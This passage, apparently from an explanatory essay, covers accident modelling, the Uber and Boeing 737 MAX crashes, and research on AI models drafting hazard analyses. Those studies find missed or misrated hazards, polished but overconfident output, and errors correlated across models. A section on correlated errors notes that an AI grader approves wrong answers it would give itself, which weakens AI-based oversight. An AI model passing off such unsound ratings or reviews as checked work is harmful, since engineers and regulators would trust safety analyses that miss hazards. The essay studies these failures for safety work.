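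Erik Hollnagel objects to the models used to explain accidents. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) describes how he groups them into three families. Sequential models describe a chain of events. Epidemiological models, which include Swiss cheese, treat an accident like a disease that breaks out when visible and hidden factors meet. Systemic models such as STAMP describe the behaviour of the system as a whole. On this view, the first two families are inadequate for complex systems, whose parts affect each other in loops. Hollnagel also points out that users of sequential models tended to treat human error as a "garbage can" for anything they couldn't link to a technical failure. This habit may partly explain statistics that attribute most accidents to operators.

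Some of the criticism of Reason is aimed at his Swiss cheese diagram. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, notes that the Swiss cheese model is one of the most popular accident models but also widely criticised, and that it appeared ten years after Reason's first model of organisational accidents, with many other versions in between. *A Critique of Pure Reason*, a blog post critical of Reason, quotes him as calling the model simply a "model for communication" in 2006.

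Reason's own doubts are harder to answer. By the late 1990s he had begun to worry that the search for distant causes had gone too far. Almost every organisation, including those without accidents, has tight budgets, production pressure and imperfect management, so these conditions do little to explain why an accident happened in one place and not another. They are also often beyond the control of anyone who might act on an accident report.

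This is a good objection to blaming "the culture" for Mars Polar Lander, but it has less force against an upstream analytic error, which can be very specific. Many aerospace projects in the 1990s were short of money, but the lander's software requirements lacked a particular sentence, and restoring its meaning took one line of code. Earlier 737s also had faulty angle-of-attack sensors and ordinary pilots, but they had no MCAS to move the stabilizer in response. An investigator can compare the two situations and identify the difference.

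Being specific also partly answers Dekker's objection. The claim that a rating was wrong is about the airplane, and it can be true even if every engineer behaved reasonably. Hollnagel's point about loops is still a useful warning, because changing one entry in an analysis can change how designers and operators behave in ways that are hard to predict. A comparison still makes sense, but it has to trace the effects of the correction through to the people using the system.

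### A test that includes the operator

To compare the analysis's contribution with the operator's, an investigator can ask whether correcting the analysis would have prevented the accident across the ordinary range of operator behaviour. The investigator first states the correction, using only information available at the time, and works out what design change would probably have followed, because changing the document alone would not protect anyone. The investigator then uses recordings, simulator sessions and uneventful trips to establish how operators really behave, and considers the outcome of good, average and poor responses within that range, with and without the correction.

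If the corrected design protects people whatever the operator does within that range, and the original design protects them only when the operator does well, it is better to fix the analysis than the operator's behavior. If many operators would have had the accident even with the corrected design, the analysis explains much less. The test doesn't divide the blame into percentages or determine whether an operator broke the law.

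| Case and operator response | Analysis as approved | Analysis corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, driver watching the road | Driver probably avoids the pedestrian or slows down | Car brakes, with the driver as backup |
| Uber, driver looking away | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Car probably avoids her or hits her at a much lower speed |
| Flight 302, crew trims fully each time and controls speed | Crew probably keeps control | MCAS stays off; crew deals with false warnings |
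| Flight 302, crew trims too little | Airplane crashes | MCAS stays off; crew still has to deal with false warnings |

### Uber's safety driver

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and attributed it to distraction by a mobile phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its poor oversight of its drivers, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing came further down the list.

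There is a case for blaming the driver first. The driver was there to watch the road, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

But the driver's attention was the only thing protecting a pedestrian the software had lost track of, and people are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. If drivers are looking away one time in a hundred when the software makes this mistake, about one such pedestrian in a hundred has no protection. Uber had also reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier, which left nobody to notice that the driver was looking at a phone.

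Judging by the companies' own tests, either Uber's later software or Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the crash without the driver's help. The corrected design therefore does not depend on whether watching a phone for a whole trip counts as ordinary behaviour.

How far the analysis can be blamed depends on which correction Uber would have made. A proper risk assessment might have led Uber to leave the software alone and add a second person to the car, or a camera that sounded an alarm when the driver looked down. That would have been sensible for an experimental vehicle, but it would have helped only as far as it kept drivers' eyes on the road. The case against Uber's analysis is strongest for corrections that would have changed the car itself. If the aim is to prevent the next death, the NTSB should have listed the lack of those corrections before the driver.

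### The crew of flight 302

Ethiopia's final report on flight 302, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but wanted the report to also state that a crew could have recovered by managing the situation properly with the procedures that existed at the time. Much of the criticism concerned trim and engine thrust. The crew did not trim the nose up far enough before using the cutout switches, and they left the thrust at its takeoff setting. The airplane kept accelerating, which made the trim wheel harder to turn by hand.

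This objection is stronger for flight 302 than for Lion Air 610, because after the first crash the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms crews should expect and how to respond.

If Boeing had traced all the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and allowed for realistic pilot responses, it would have had strong reasons to make MCAS compare the two sensors. With that comparison, MCAS would have stayed off, and nothing would have been pushing the nose down while the crew dealt with a shaking control column, conflicting airspeed readings and too much thrust. They could still have crashed if they handled those problems badly enough.

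Under the original design of MCAS, the outcome depended heavily on who was flying. Three crews are known to have faced MCAS with a false sensor reading. Two crashed, and the crew that landed safely had an extra pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they count against an analysis that assumed pilots could be relied on to cope.

The American and French criticism of the Ethiopian pilots can be entirely correct and Boeing's analysis can still be flawed. If they were ordinary airline pilots and did not respond as Boeing had assumed, their mistakes are evidence against the assumption. The criticism would excuse the analysis only if this crew had performed far worse than airline crews normally do under the same conditions, and the Lion Air recordings make that harder to believe. A better answer would come from testing a cross-section of airline crews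 in a simulator, with the stick shaker active and the airspeed readings disagreeing, and counting how many recover, which Boeing could have done in 2016.

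## What mistakes do AI models make when they write a hazard analysis?

People made all the analytic errors described so far. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write requirements and hazard analyses. An AI-generated analysis is a requirement, hazard list, risk rating or safety argument that a model drafted wholly or partly. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that engineering teams increasingly use models to draft fault trees and fill in FMEA tables, and that some vendors promise to cut certification work by 60 to 80 percent.

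*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on such uses. In studies that relied mainly on prompts, models quickly produced useful candidate entries, but they also missed rare hazards, wrote generic or duplicate entries, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak safeguards.

A hurried engineer could make any of these mistakes, but a model usually also lacks the manufacturer's private records. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the example of an infusion pump, where analysts have to consider late detection of a blocked tube, misleading alarms, staff working under time pressure and how sensitive a particular patient is. Much of the evidence on these points is in complaints, test reports and design documents that are probably not in any public model's training data.

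To measure how often models get a rating wrong, researchers need many hazards that experts have already rated on a common scale, such as the car industry's.

### How a hazard in a car gets its rating

Carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Analysts imagine a malfunction, such as unwanted acceleration, in a particular driving situation. They then choose a class for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how likely the car is to be in that situation) and controllability (how well the driver or others could avoid the harm).

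| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
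| 4 | (not used) | High probability | (not used) |

A lookup table turns the three classes into a safety level, from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. NHTSA reproduces the table in a study of automated lane centering, a function that steers a car to keep it in its lane. When all three classes are 1 or above, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower total gives QM, for "quality management", which means that the standard imposes no special safety requirement beyond the manufacturer's ordinary quality controls.

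Suppose a fault makes a car surge forward while its driver is parking. The analysts expect severe injuries that the victim would probably survive (S2), rate the probability of being in this situation as medium (E3), and think the driver could normally brake in time (C2). The total is 7, so the hazard gets level A. If an analyst instead thinks braking in time would be simple (C1), the total is 6 and the hazard drops to QM. The engineers then no longer have to meet any special safety requirement to prevent the surge, even though the fault and the injuries are the same.

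To rate controllability, analysts have to assume how people will react, as Boeing did when it assumed that pilots would retrim, and a hazard's overall rating can depend heavily on that assumption. In NHTSA's study, a lane-centering system that steers too little is rated level B if the driver is paying attention and level D if not. NHTSA cites one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on rating controllability in automated vehicles, so analysts must decide how much to expect of the driver.

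Analysts rate each hazard in many situations, 48 in NHTSA's study, and the hazard takes the highest level it gets in any of them. If an analyst rates one situation too low, a correct rating for another may make up for it. But taking the highest level doesn't help if the analyst makes the same mistake in every situation.

### Nine models and 3,000 cases

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models do hazard analysis. Their data set, published in September, contains 3,000 cases from real automotive projects that certified safety engineers had analysed in workshops. The malfunction is always drive force that the driver did not ask for, but the road, weather, visibility, speeds and surrounding traffic vary. Wu and colleagues set aside 1,000 cases for the test.

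The nine models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each case, a model had to describe the accident and the people at risk, and rate severity, exposure and controllability. These ratings determined the safety level through the lookup table. The model received three other cases with the engineers' answers as examples. Wu and colleagues ran the test in two ways, once with the examples and a short instruction, and once telling the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

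Another AI model graded the descriptions from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues found that its grades agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. Without written reasoning, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.20 for the chain of events that led to the accident and how well it fitted the situation. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible hazard narratives, but these scores suggest that a narrative can name the right victims and still differ greatly from the engineers' account of how they are hurt.

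The models did badly at rating the risk. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the safety level, at 0.261 out of a possible 1, and it chose the same level as the engineers in 41.5 percent of cases. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level, with rare levels counting as much as common ones. The F1 score for a level combines the share of cases the model put there that belonged there with the share of cases belonging there that the model found.

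The most dangerous mistake is to rate a real hazard QM, because the hazard then gets no special protection. Overall, the nine models did this in 14.9 percent of the cases that the engineers had placed in levels A to C, and in 41.0 percent when the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Measure | Examples only | Examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards rated QM, all models | 14.9% | 41.0% |
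| Level C hazards (the highest in the data) rated QM, all models | 10.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5: macro-F1 for safety level | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.5: correct safety levels | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B: macro-F1 for safety level | 0.178 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3.5-122B: correct safety levels | 23.7% | 53.3% |

The share of correct levels can be misleading because the data set is skewed towards QM. A model that answers QM more often can be right more often overall while missing more real hazards. With written reasoning, the share of correct levels rose for at least six of the nine models, even though the models together missed far more hazards. A company that chose its prompt by the share of correct levels could easily choose the more dangerous one.

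It is unclear why written reasoning had this effect. Scores for severity and controllability fell for every model, although estimates of how long a fault could last before it became dangerous improved on average. Some models already reason internally before they answer, so the result does not show that reasoning itself is harmful. But an engineer who asks a model to explain its rating in the hope of getting a more careful one may get a worse rating with a persuasive explanation.

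Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that uses no AI. It assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed between the vehicles. It bases exposure on road type and lowers it by one class in bad weather or poor visibility. It uses only two controllability ratings, chosen by whether the car has a driver and how far away the other road user is.

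This program, a few fixed rules that an engineer could check by hand, scored 0.171 for the safety level. It did well below GPT-5.5's best result but beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. It beat 12 of the 18 on severity and 13 on controllability, but none on exposure.

### Missing context and misjudged drivers

When Wu and colleagues examined the errors, they found that models often identified the malfunction but left out details of the situation, such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers had described a car that accelerated by itself on a downhill urban road and hit a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car that accelerated on a straight urban road and hit the vehicle ahead, leaving out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver can stop in time. The comparison may be a little unfair, because Wu and colleagues'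 summary of the scenario does not mention a slope either.

A general description of a hazard can be true but leave out the detail that makes the hazard serious, as "delivery stops" does for the imaginary infusion pump.

The models also often misjudged what a driver could do. In one example, a car travelling at 40 km/h was slowing down near an urban intersection while a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which add up to 8 and give level B. The model's ratings matched on exposure and severity, but its controllability rating was C3, for a total of 10 and level D. Wu and colleagues think this rating reflected how bad the collision would be and did not account for the distance available for braking.

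Rating a hazard too high is safer than rating it too low, but it still causes problems. A hazard takes the highest level it gets in any situation, so one wrong D among dozens of correct ratings can put the whole hazard at D. The manufacturer then pays for protection it does not need, and its engineers have less time for other hazards. If this happens often, the engineers may start to discount the model's high ratings, much as the nurses stopped hurrying to pressure alarms.

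The engineers' own rating in this example is open to question. They considered the situation simply controllable, although the car was producing drive force that the driver had not asked for. At a steady 40 km/h, a car covers 33 metres in about three seconds. The engineers may well have been right, but Boeing also expected pilots to respond within three seconds.

### How far to trust the scores

SAFARI treats the engineers' ratings as correct. Two engineers reviewed every case and agreed about 90 percent of the time, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. But they were reviewing existing analyses, so this figure may overstate how often two engineers would agree if each wrote an analysis from scratch.

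Siddique argues that experts can legitimately disagree, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. The right rating also depends on where people use the system. An unexpected robot arm movement may deserve a low rating in a supervised factory and a critical one in the home of an elderly person with dementia.

A data set of approved hazard analyses can also contain errors. If Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS had been one of the reference answers, a model that rated the hazard higher would have lost marks for it.

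Wu and colleagues do not report how well a human engineer would do with the same eleven fields of information and three examples. The people in the original workshops may have known things about the cars that those fields leave out. The score of 0.261 is therefore a better guide to how well a model rates a situation from a short description, and doesn't measure the gap between AI and human analysts.

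The test also covers only one malfunction, and models may do better or worse on faults in brakes or steering. Some levels are rare in the data, so a few cases can noticeably change the macro-F1. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may make fewer of the same mistakes. False QM ratings are still worth measuring separately, because a newer model could improve its overall score without making fewer of the errors that matter most.

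### Why reproducing a published example proves little

Before a regulator accepts a system, its makers may have to write an assurance argument, which explains why the system is safe enough and links each claim to evidence. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether proposals to have AI models help with this had any scientific basis. They found 14 works, some of which proposed more than one use. Seven proposed using models to write arguments or parts of them, six to find "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a claim), and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal notation.

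Only eight of the 14 works described a test of how well the idea worked. Four of them quizzed models about the notations engineers use for these arguments. The questions in one quiz included how many kinds of element a diagram has and whether one element can have several others beneath it. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in online manuals. A model that answers such questions correctly may still be unable to judge whether an argument holds.

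Six works tested whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from the assurance case for a system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams. The model fully reproduced more than half of the doubts analysts had recorded and missed fewer than 15 percent.

Tests like this did not persuade Graydon and Lehman. The examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might only have been repeating what it had seen. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real safety work involves. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field.

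The models in those studies are now old, but this objection still applies. Newer models have probably seen more of the published examples, so a good score on one of those examples is harder to interpret. SAFARI largely avoids the problem because its cases came from industrial projects, not textbooks. But Wu and colleagues have now made the data available, so later models may train on the answers.

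In the collider test, GPT-3.5 struggled to raise doubts about unstated assumptions, such as whether the protection system monitored the right signal. A model that accepts the assumptions in its input would do little to catch an error like the one that destroyed Ariane 5, even if it can list many other doubts.

A model's hazard analysis can also resemble an expert's without being sound. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o, carry out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. In this method, analysts go through the diagram of an industrial plant and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a pressure rose. All four models' worksheets scored above 86 percent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

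The safeguards in these worksheets were mostly procedures for people to follow. Procedures can fail when people have the wrong information, as the signallers did on the Cambrian lines.

Models have also had trouble with methods that cover more than broken parts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and a similar method on their own. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its previous answers. Failing to follow up is a serious problem in STPA because each step builds on the one before. These weaknesses could also lead a model to overlook accidents like the one at the chemical reactor, where every component worked as specified.

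Earlier studies found similar problems. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), an MIT PSAS workshop presentation, ChatGPT missed in every iteration some of the satellite hazards that human analysts had found. Siddique cites another early study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

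Some mistakes come from how people use the models. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that a single request for a list of hazards often produces inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace. Researchers are starting to build tools that divide the work into steps and check the results, including one in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) that applies STPA to itself.

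### Hazards that experts had missed

Some of the best evidence in favour of AI comes from radiotherapy, the field in which the Therac-25 injured patients. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center developed the Radiation Planning Assistant, web-based software that outlines organs and tumours on a scan and plans the treatment. Experts had already analysed it twice with FMEA, listing 68 possible failures for one type of treatment and later 290 in a broader analysis.

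In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) then looked for failures that both analyses had missed. Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the software, each questioned a model of their choice. Some gave the model the user manual, and others asked about particular risks, such as errors in handling data. The models were ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller ones.

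Together they produced 190 candidate failures. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were in neither of the earlier analyses. The experts scored each of these from 1 to 10 for how severe it was, how often it might occur and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Three of the new failures had a number above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study.

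All three concerned people's responsibilities. The highest-scoring, at 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, was that staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the software had already done it. In the other two, staff left the responsibility to somebody else without saying so, or nobody had the job of checking the outlines. These were useful additions because analysts using FMEA easily overlook such problems.

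Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the most serious failures. They considered several plausible but said their own procedures made them less likely. They also agreed that staff who believed the software had "already checked everything" could become complacent.

It is harder to say how much of this success was due to AI, because Nair and colleagues did not have a comparable group of experts search for new failures without a model. A third meeting of experienced people, told to look for whatever the first two had missed, might also have found some of these failures. The top failure also resembles an earlier entry about staff omitting quality checks, although Nair and colleagues argue that its cause is different. Most of the 79 failures were minor, with an average score of 36.

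Graydon and Lehman suggest that if a model helps because it has learned common patterns of doubt, engineers might get the same benefit from a checklist of those patterns. A fair trial would give one team a model, another a checklist and a third only extra time. Independent experts would then judge what each team had found.

The result deserves weight even without such a trial. The experts had a real system and two previous analyses, and they still accepted three serious risks as new. They also checked every suggestion, so the 44 poor ones took up their time but did not end up in the analysis. The study shows that a model can add to experts' work, but not how many of the earlier failures a model would have found by itself, so it doesn't support leaving the experts out.

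Other recent studies have also had good results when experts and models worked together. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, used ChatGPT to analyse the risks of four industrial machines, with feedback from an expert. The results fully matched the reference analyses and added extra scenarios and unusual cases. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. An expert's feedback can also lead a model to the expected answer, so the full match is partly due to the expert. The extra scenarios are better evidence of the model's contribution.

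Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared models' hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers and concluded that the models were useful aids but not replacements. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, also reported promising results when people validated a model's FMEA. But poor diagrams made the output much less precise, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect failures.

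Models have generally been better at suggesting hazards than at rating them. Siddique reports that in research on consumer products by Collier and co-workers, models were adequate at imagining hazards but struggled with numerical risk assessment. In the radiotherapy study, the models gave the 79 new failures an average severity of 7.3, while the experts gave them 4.1. The models' average risk priority number was 110, about three times the experts' 36.

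In SAFARI, the models rated some hazards too high but also dropped many real ones to QM, so no fixed correction to the ratings would work. The radiotherapy models also ranked the failures in a different order from the experts. Nair and colleagues found a concordance index of 0.53 between the two rankings, which means that the models and the experts agreed on which of two failures was riskier in about 53 percent of pairs, hardly better than chance.

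This did no harm in the radiotherapy study, because the experts scored all 79 failures without looking at the models' scores. A team with less time might review only the ten failures that the model ranked highest. It would be choosing almost at random, and could easily leave out the failure that the experts considered the greatest risk, a skipped quality check.

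## How could an AI mistake pass review and stay hidden?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the claim came from a chatbot, and stopped the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

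An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, according to CNN's account as summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment.

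A similar mistake would be harder to catch in a hazard analysis than in this intelligence report. The report made a specific claim that officials could compare with the underlying intelligence, but a hazard that nobody listed leaves no claim to check. Officials also had a reason to look again because the military was about to do something drastic, whereas the next step after engineers approve a hazard analysis is usually months of ordinary design work. But a hazard analysis could gain authority the same way the report's claim did, by appearing in a familiar format that gave readers no sign a chatbot had produced it.

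### A familiar format

Reviewers tend to look harder at an analysis that seems careless. An engineer who has not thought much about a pump's alarms may leave rows blank or misuse terms, which gives reviewers a useful hint. An AI model can fill every row in the same competent prose, whether or not the entries are well founded. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, warn the nuclear industry that models' polished answers may convey more confidence than they deserve.

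Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even though one team thought through every failure and used AI only for formatting, while the other accepted a model's list without searching for more. An assessor should check the second table for what models tend to leave out, such as the slippery roads and poor visibility missing from many of the descriptions that Wu and colleagues examined. But an assessor who sees only the tables can't tell which one needs this check.

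People have also made weak analyses look convincing without AI. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25, for example, gave precise probabilities with no apparent basis. But AI makes this much easier to do by accident, because the analyst can produce a convincing analysis without noticing that its basis is missing.

### Reviewing what is on the page

A reviewer can check every entry in a draft and still have no reason to think of one that is missing. For example, Lybeck and colleagues asked an assistant based on GPT-4o, in three different wordings, how stress affects the time that nuclear control room operators need to complete an action. Each time, the assistant answered that stress slows operators down, which is often true, but it never mentioned that some kinds of acute stress speed people up and cause more errors.

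The three answers were consistent with each other. An analyst who relied on them might plan for an operator who responds too late, but not for one who quickly does the wrong thing. The questions were part of one conversation, so the first answer may have influenced the others, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But people often check an AI's answer by asking again, and here that would have given them false reassurance.

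Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI draft narrows a reviewer's search, and describes four causes. The draft's categories shape what the reviewer thinks of as a hazard. Checking the listed entries leaves less time to look for others. A reviewer who thinks of something the model left out may doubt that it matters. And managers who see a draft produced in minutes may shorten the schedule. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking what the AI found, but nobody has measured this in safety engineering.

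### How often people follow bad advice

Psychologists have studied a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

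*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured errors of commission among medical experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25 percent. The experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. The rate must be higher among the cases in which the AI was wrong, since the 560 include cases in which it was right. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

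Reviewers may also leave a mistake in place because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Adding a hazard to a finished analysis takes a lot of work, because someone has to rate it, derive requirements from it and perhaps reopen the design.

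There is also evidence that experts resist bad advice fairly well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

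Safety engineers reviewing a hazard analysis are experts doing their own job, so they would probably accept a wrong entry less readily than the online workers did. But the tumour experts could compare the AI's number with their own, and a reviewer has nothing to compare when neither they nor the model has thought of a hazard. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that when an AI focused on one task leaves out a safety problem, a person who trusts it is unlikely to find the problem independently. This prediction comes from earlier research on automation bias and needs a direct test with hazard analyses.

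### Ten missing hazards

Suppose a system has 200 hazards and an AI draft leaves out 10 of them. The harm depends on whether the reviewer tends to miss the same hazards as the model. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| | Reviewer with different blind spots | Reviewer with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missing from the draft | 10 | 10 |
| Share of these that the reviewer misses | 20% | 70% |
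| Hazards the reviewer adds | 8 | 3 |
| Hazards still missing | 2 | 7 |
| Share of all hazards on the final list | 99% | 96.5% |

Both final lists look nearly complete, and nobody on the project knows that the true total is 200. A manager sees only that one reviewer made eight additions and the other made three, so the second draft seems better, although the two were equally bad. If the company tracks how many corrections reviewers make to its AI drafts, it could mistake a decline in the reviewers' independence for an improvement in the model.

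A second reviewer who also misses 20 percent, independently of the first, would reduce the two remaining hazards to 0.4 on average. But another reviewer with the model's blind spots might miss all seven.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI with a mediocre detection rate can still make people much safer if it notices hazards they tend to miss. By the same arithmetic, if an engineer has overlooked 20 of the 200 hazards, a model that finds only 70 percent of hazards would find 14 of those 20, provided its misses are unrelated to the engineer's. The radiotherapy team benefited in this way when it used models to search for failures missing from two earlier analyses.

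### Tests that come from the same draft

Tests may not catch what the reviewer missed. The testers of both the imaginary infusion pump and Mars Polar Lander worked from faulty requirements. But in both cases several people worked on the documents, and any of them might have questioned the requirements.

A team could have one AI model write the hazard list, the requirements and the test cases in an afternoon. An assumption that a nurse would restart the pump promptly could then underlie all three documents without anyone having considered it. One remedy is to have a clinician set the pass mark without seeing the draft.

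### Second opinions from other models

A company could ask a different model to review the draft, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

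Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

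When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. An AI reviewer could likewise approve a wrong severity rating if it would have assigned the same rating.

Newer tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so voting often discarded it.

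This is a reason not to build a hazard list by vote. A team can instead keep every hazard that any model suggests and have people remove the poor ones, which takes time but preserves a good suggestion that only one model made. Severity ratings are harder to combine because each hazard can have only one, and agreement among models is weak evidence that the rating is correct.

People's errors seem to be less alike than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The measure accounts for part of the high figure, because two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have identical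 errors. The models are also old, so the gap between people and current models could be larger or smaller.

### The same omission in many projects

If ten manufacturers all use the same model, they may all overlook a hazard that at least one of ten separate teams of analysts might have listed. Kim and colleagues tested a similar effect in a simulated job market in which each firm picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random and independently. Presumably any sensible firm would have rejected some of those applicants, so the comparison overstates the harm, but it illustrates that 20 separate decisions can provide little protection.

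The loss of variety in hazard analyses also makes errors harder to discover. Comparison with the Therac-20, which still had its interlocks, helped show what the Therac-25 lacked. A regulator who finds the same hazards in each of ten pump analyses might reasonably conclude that the list is complete. But once someone finds an omission that comes from a shared tool, every company that knows it used the tool can look for the same omission.

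### AI in licensing and rulemaking

Regulators have begun to use AI as well. In June 2026, Basia Sall, chief data officer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said it was shortening the agency's licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The commission would have to measure separately whether faster reviews still catch errors. If an applicant drafts its safety documents with one model and the commission examines them with a similar one, the review may be less independent than it appears.

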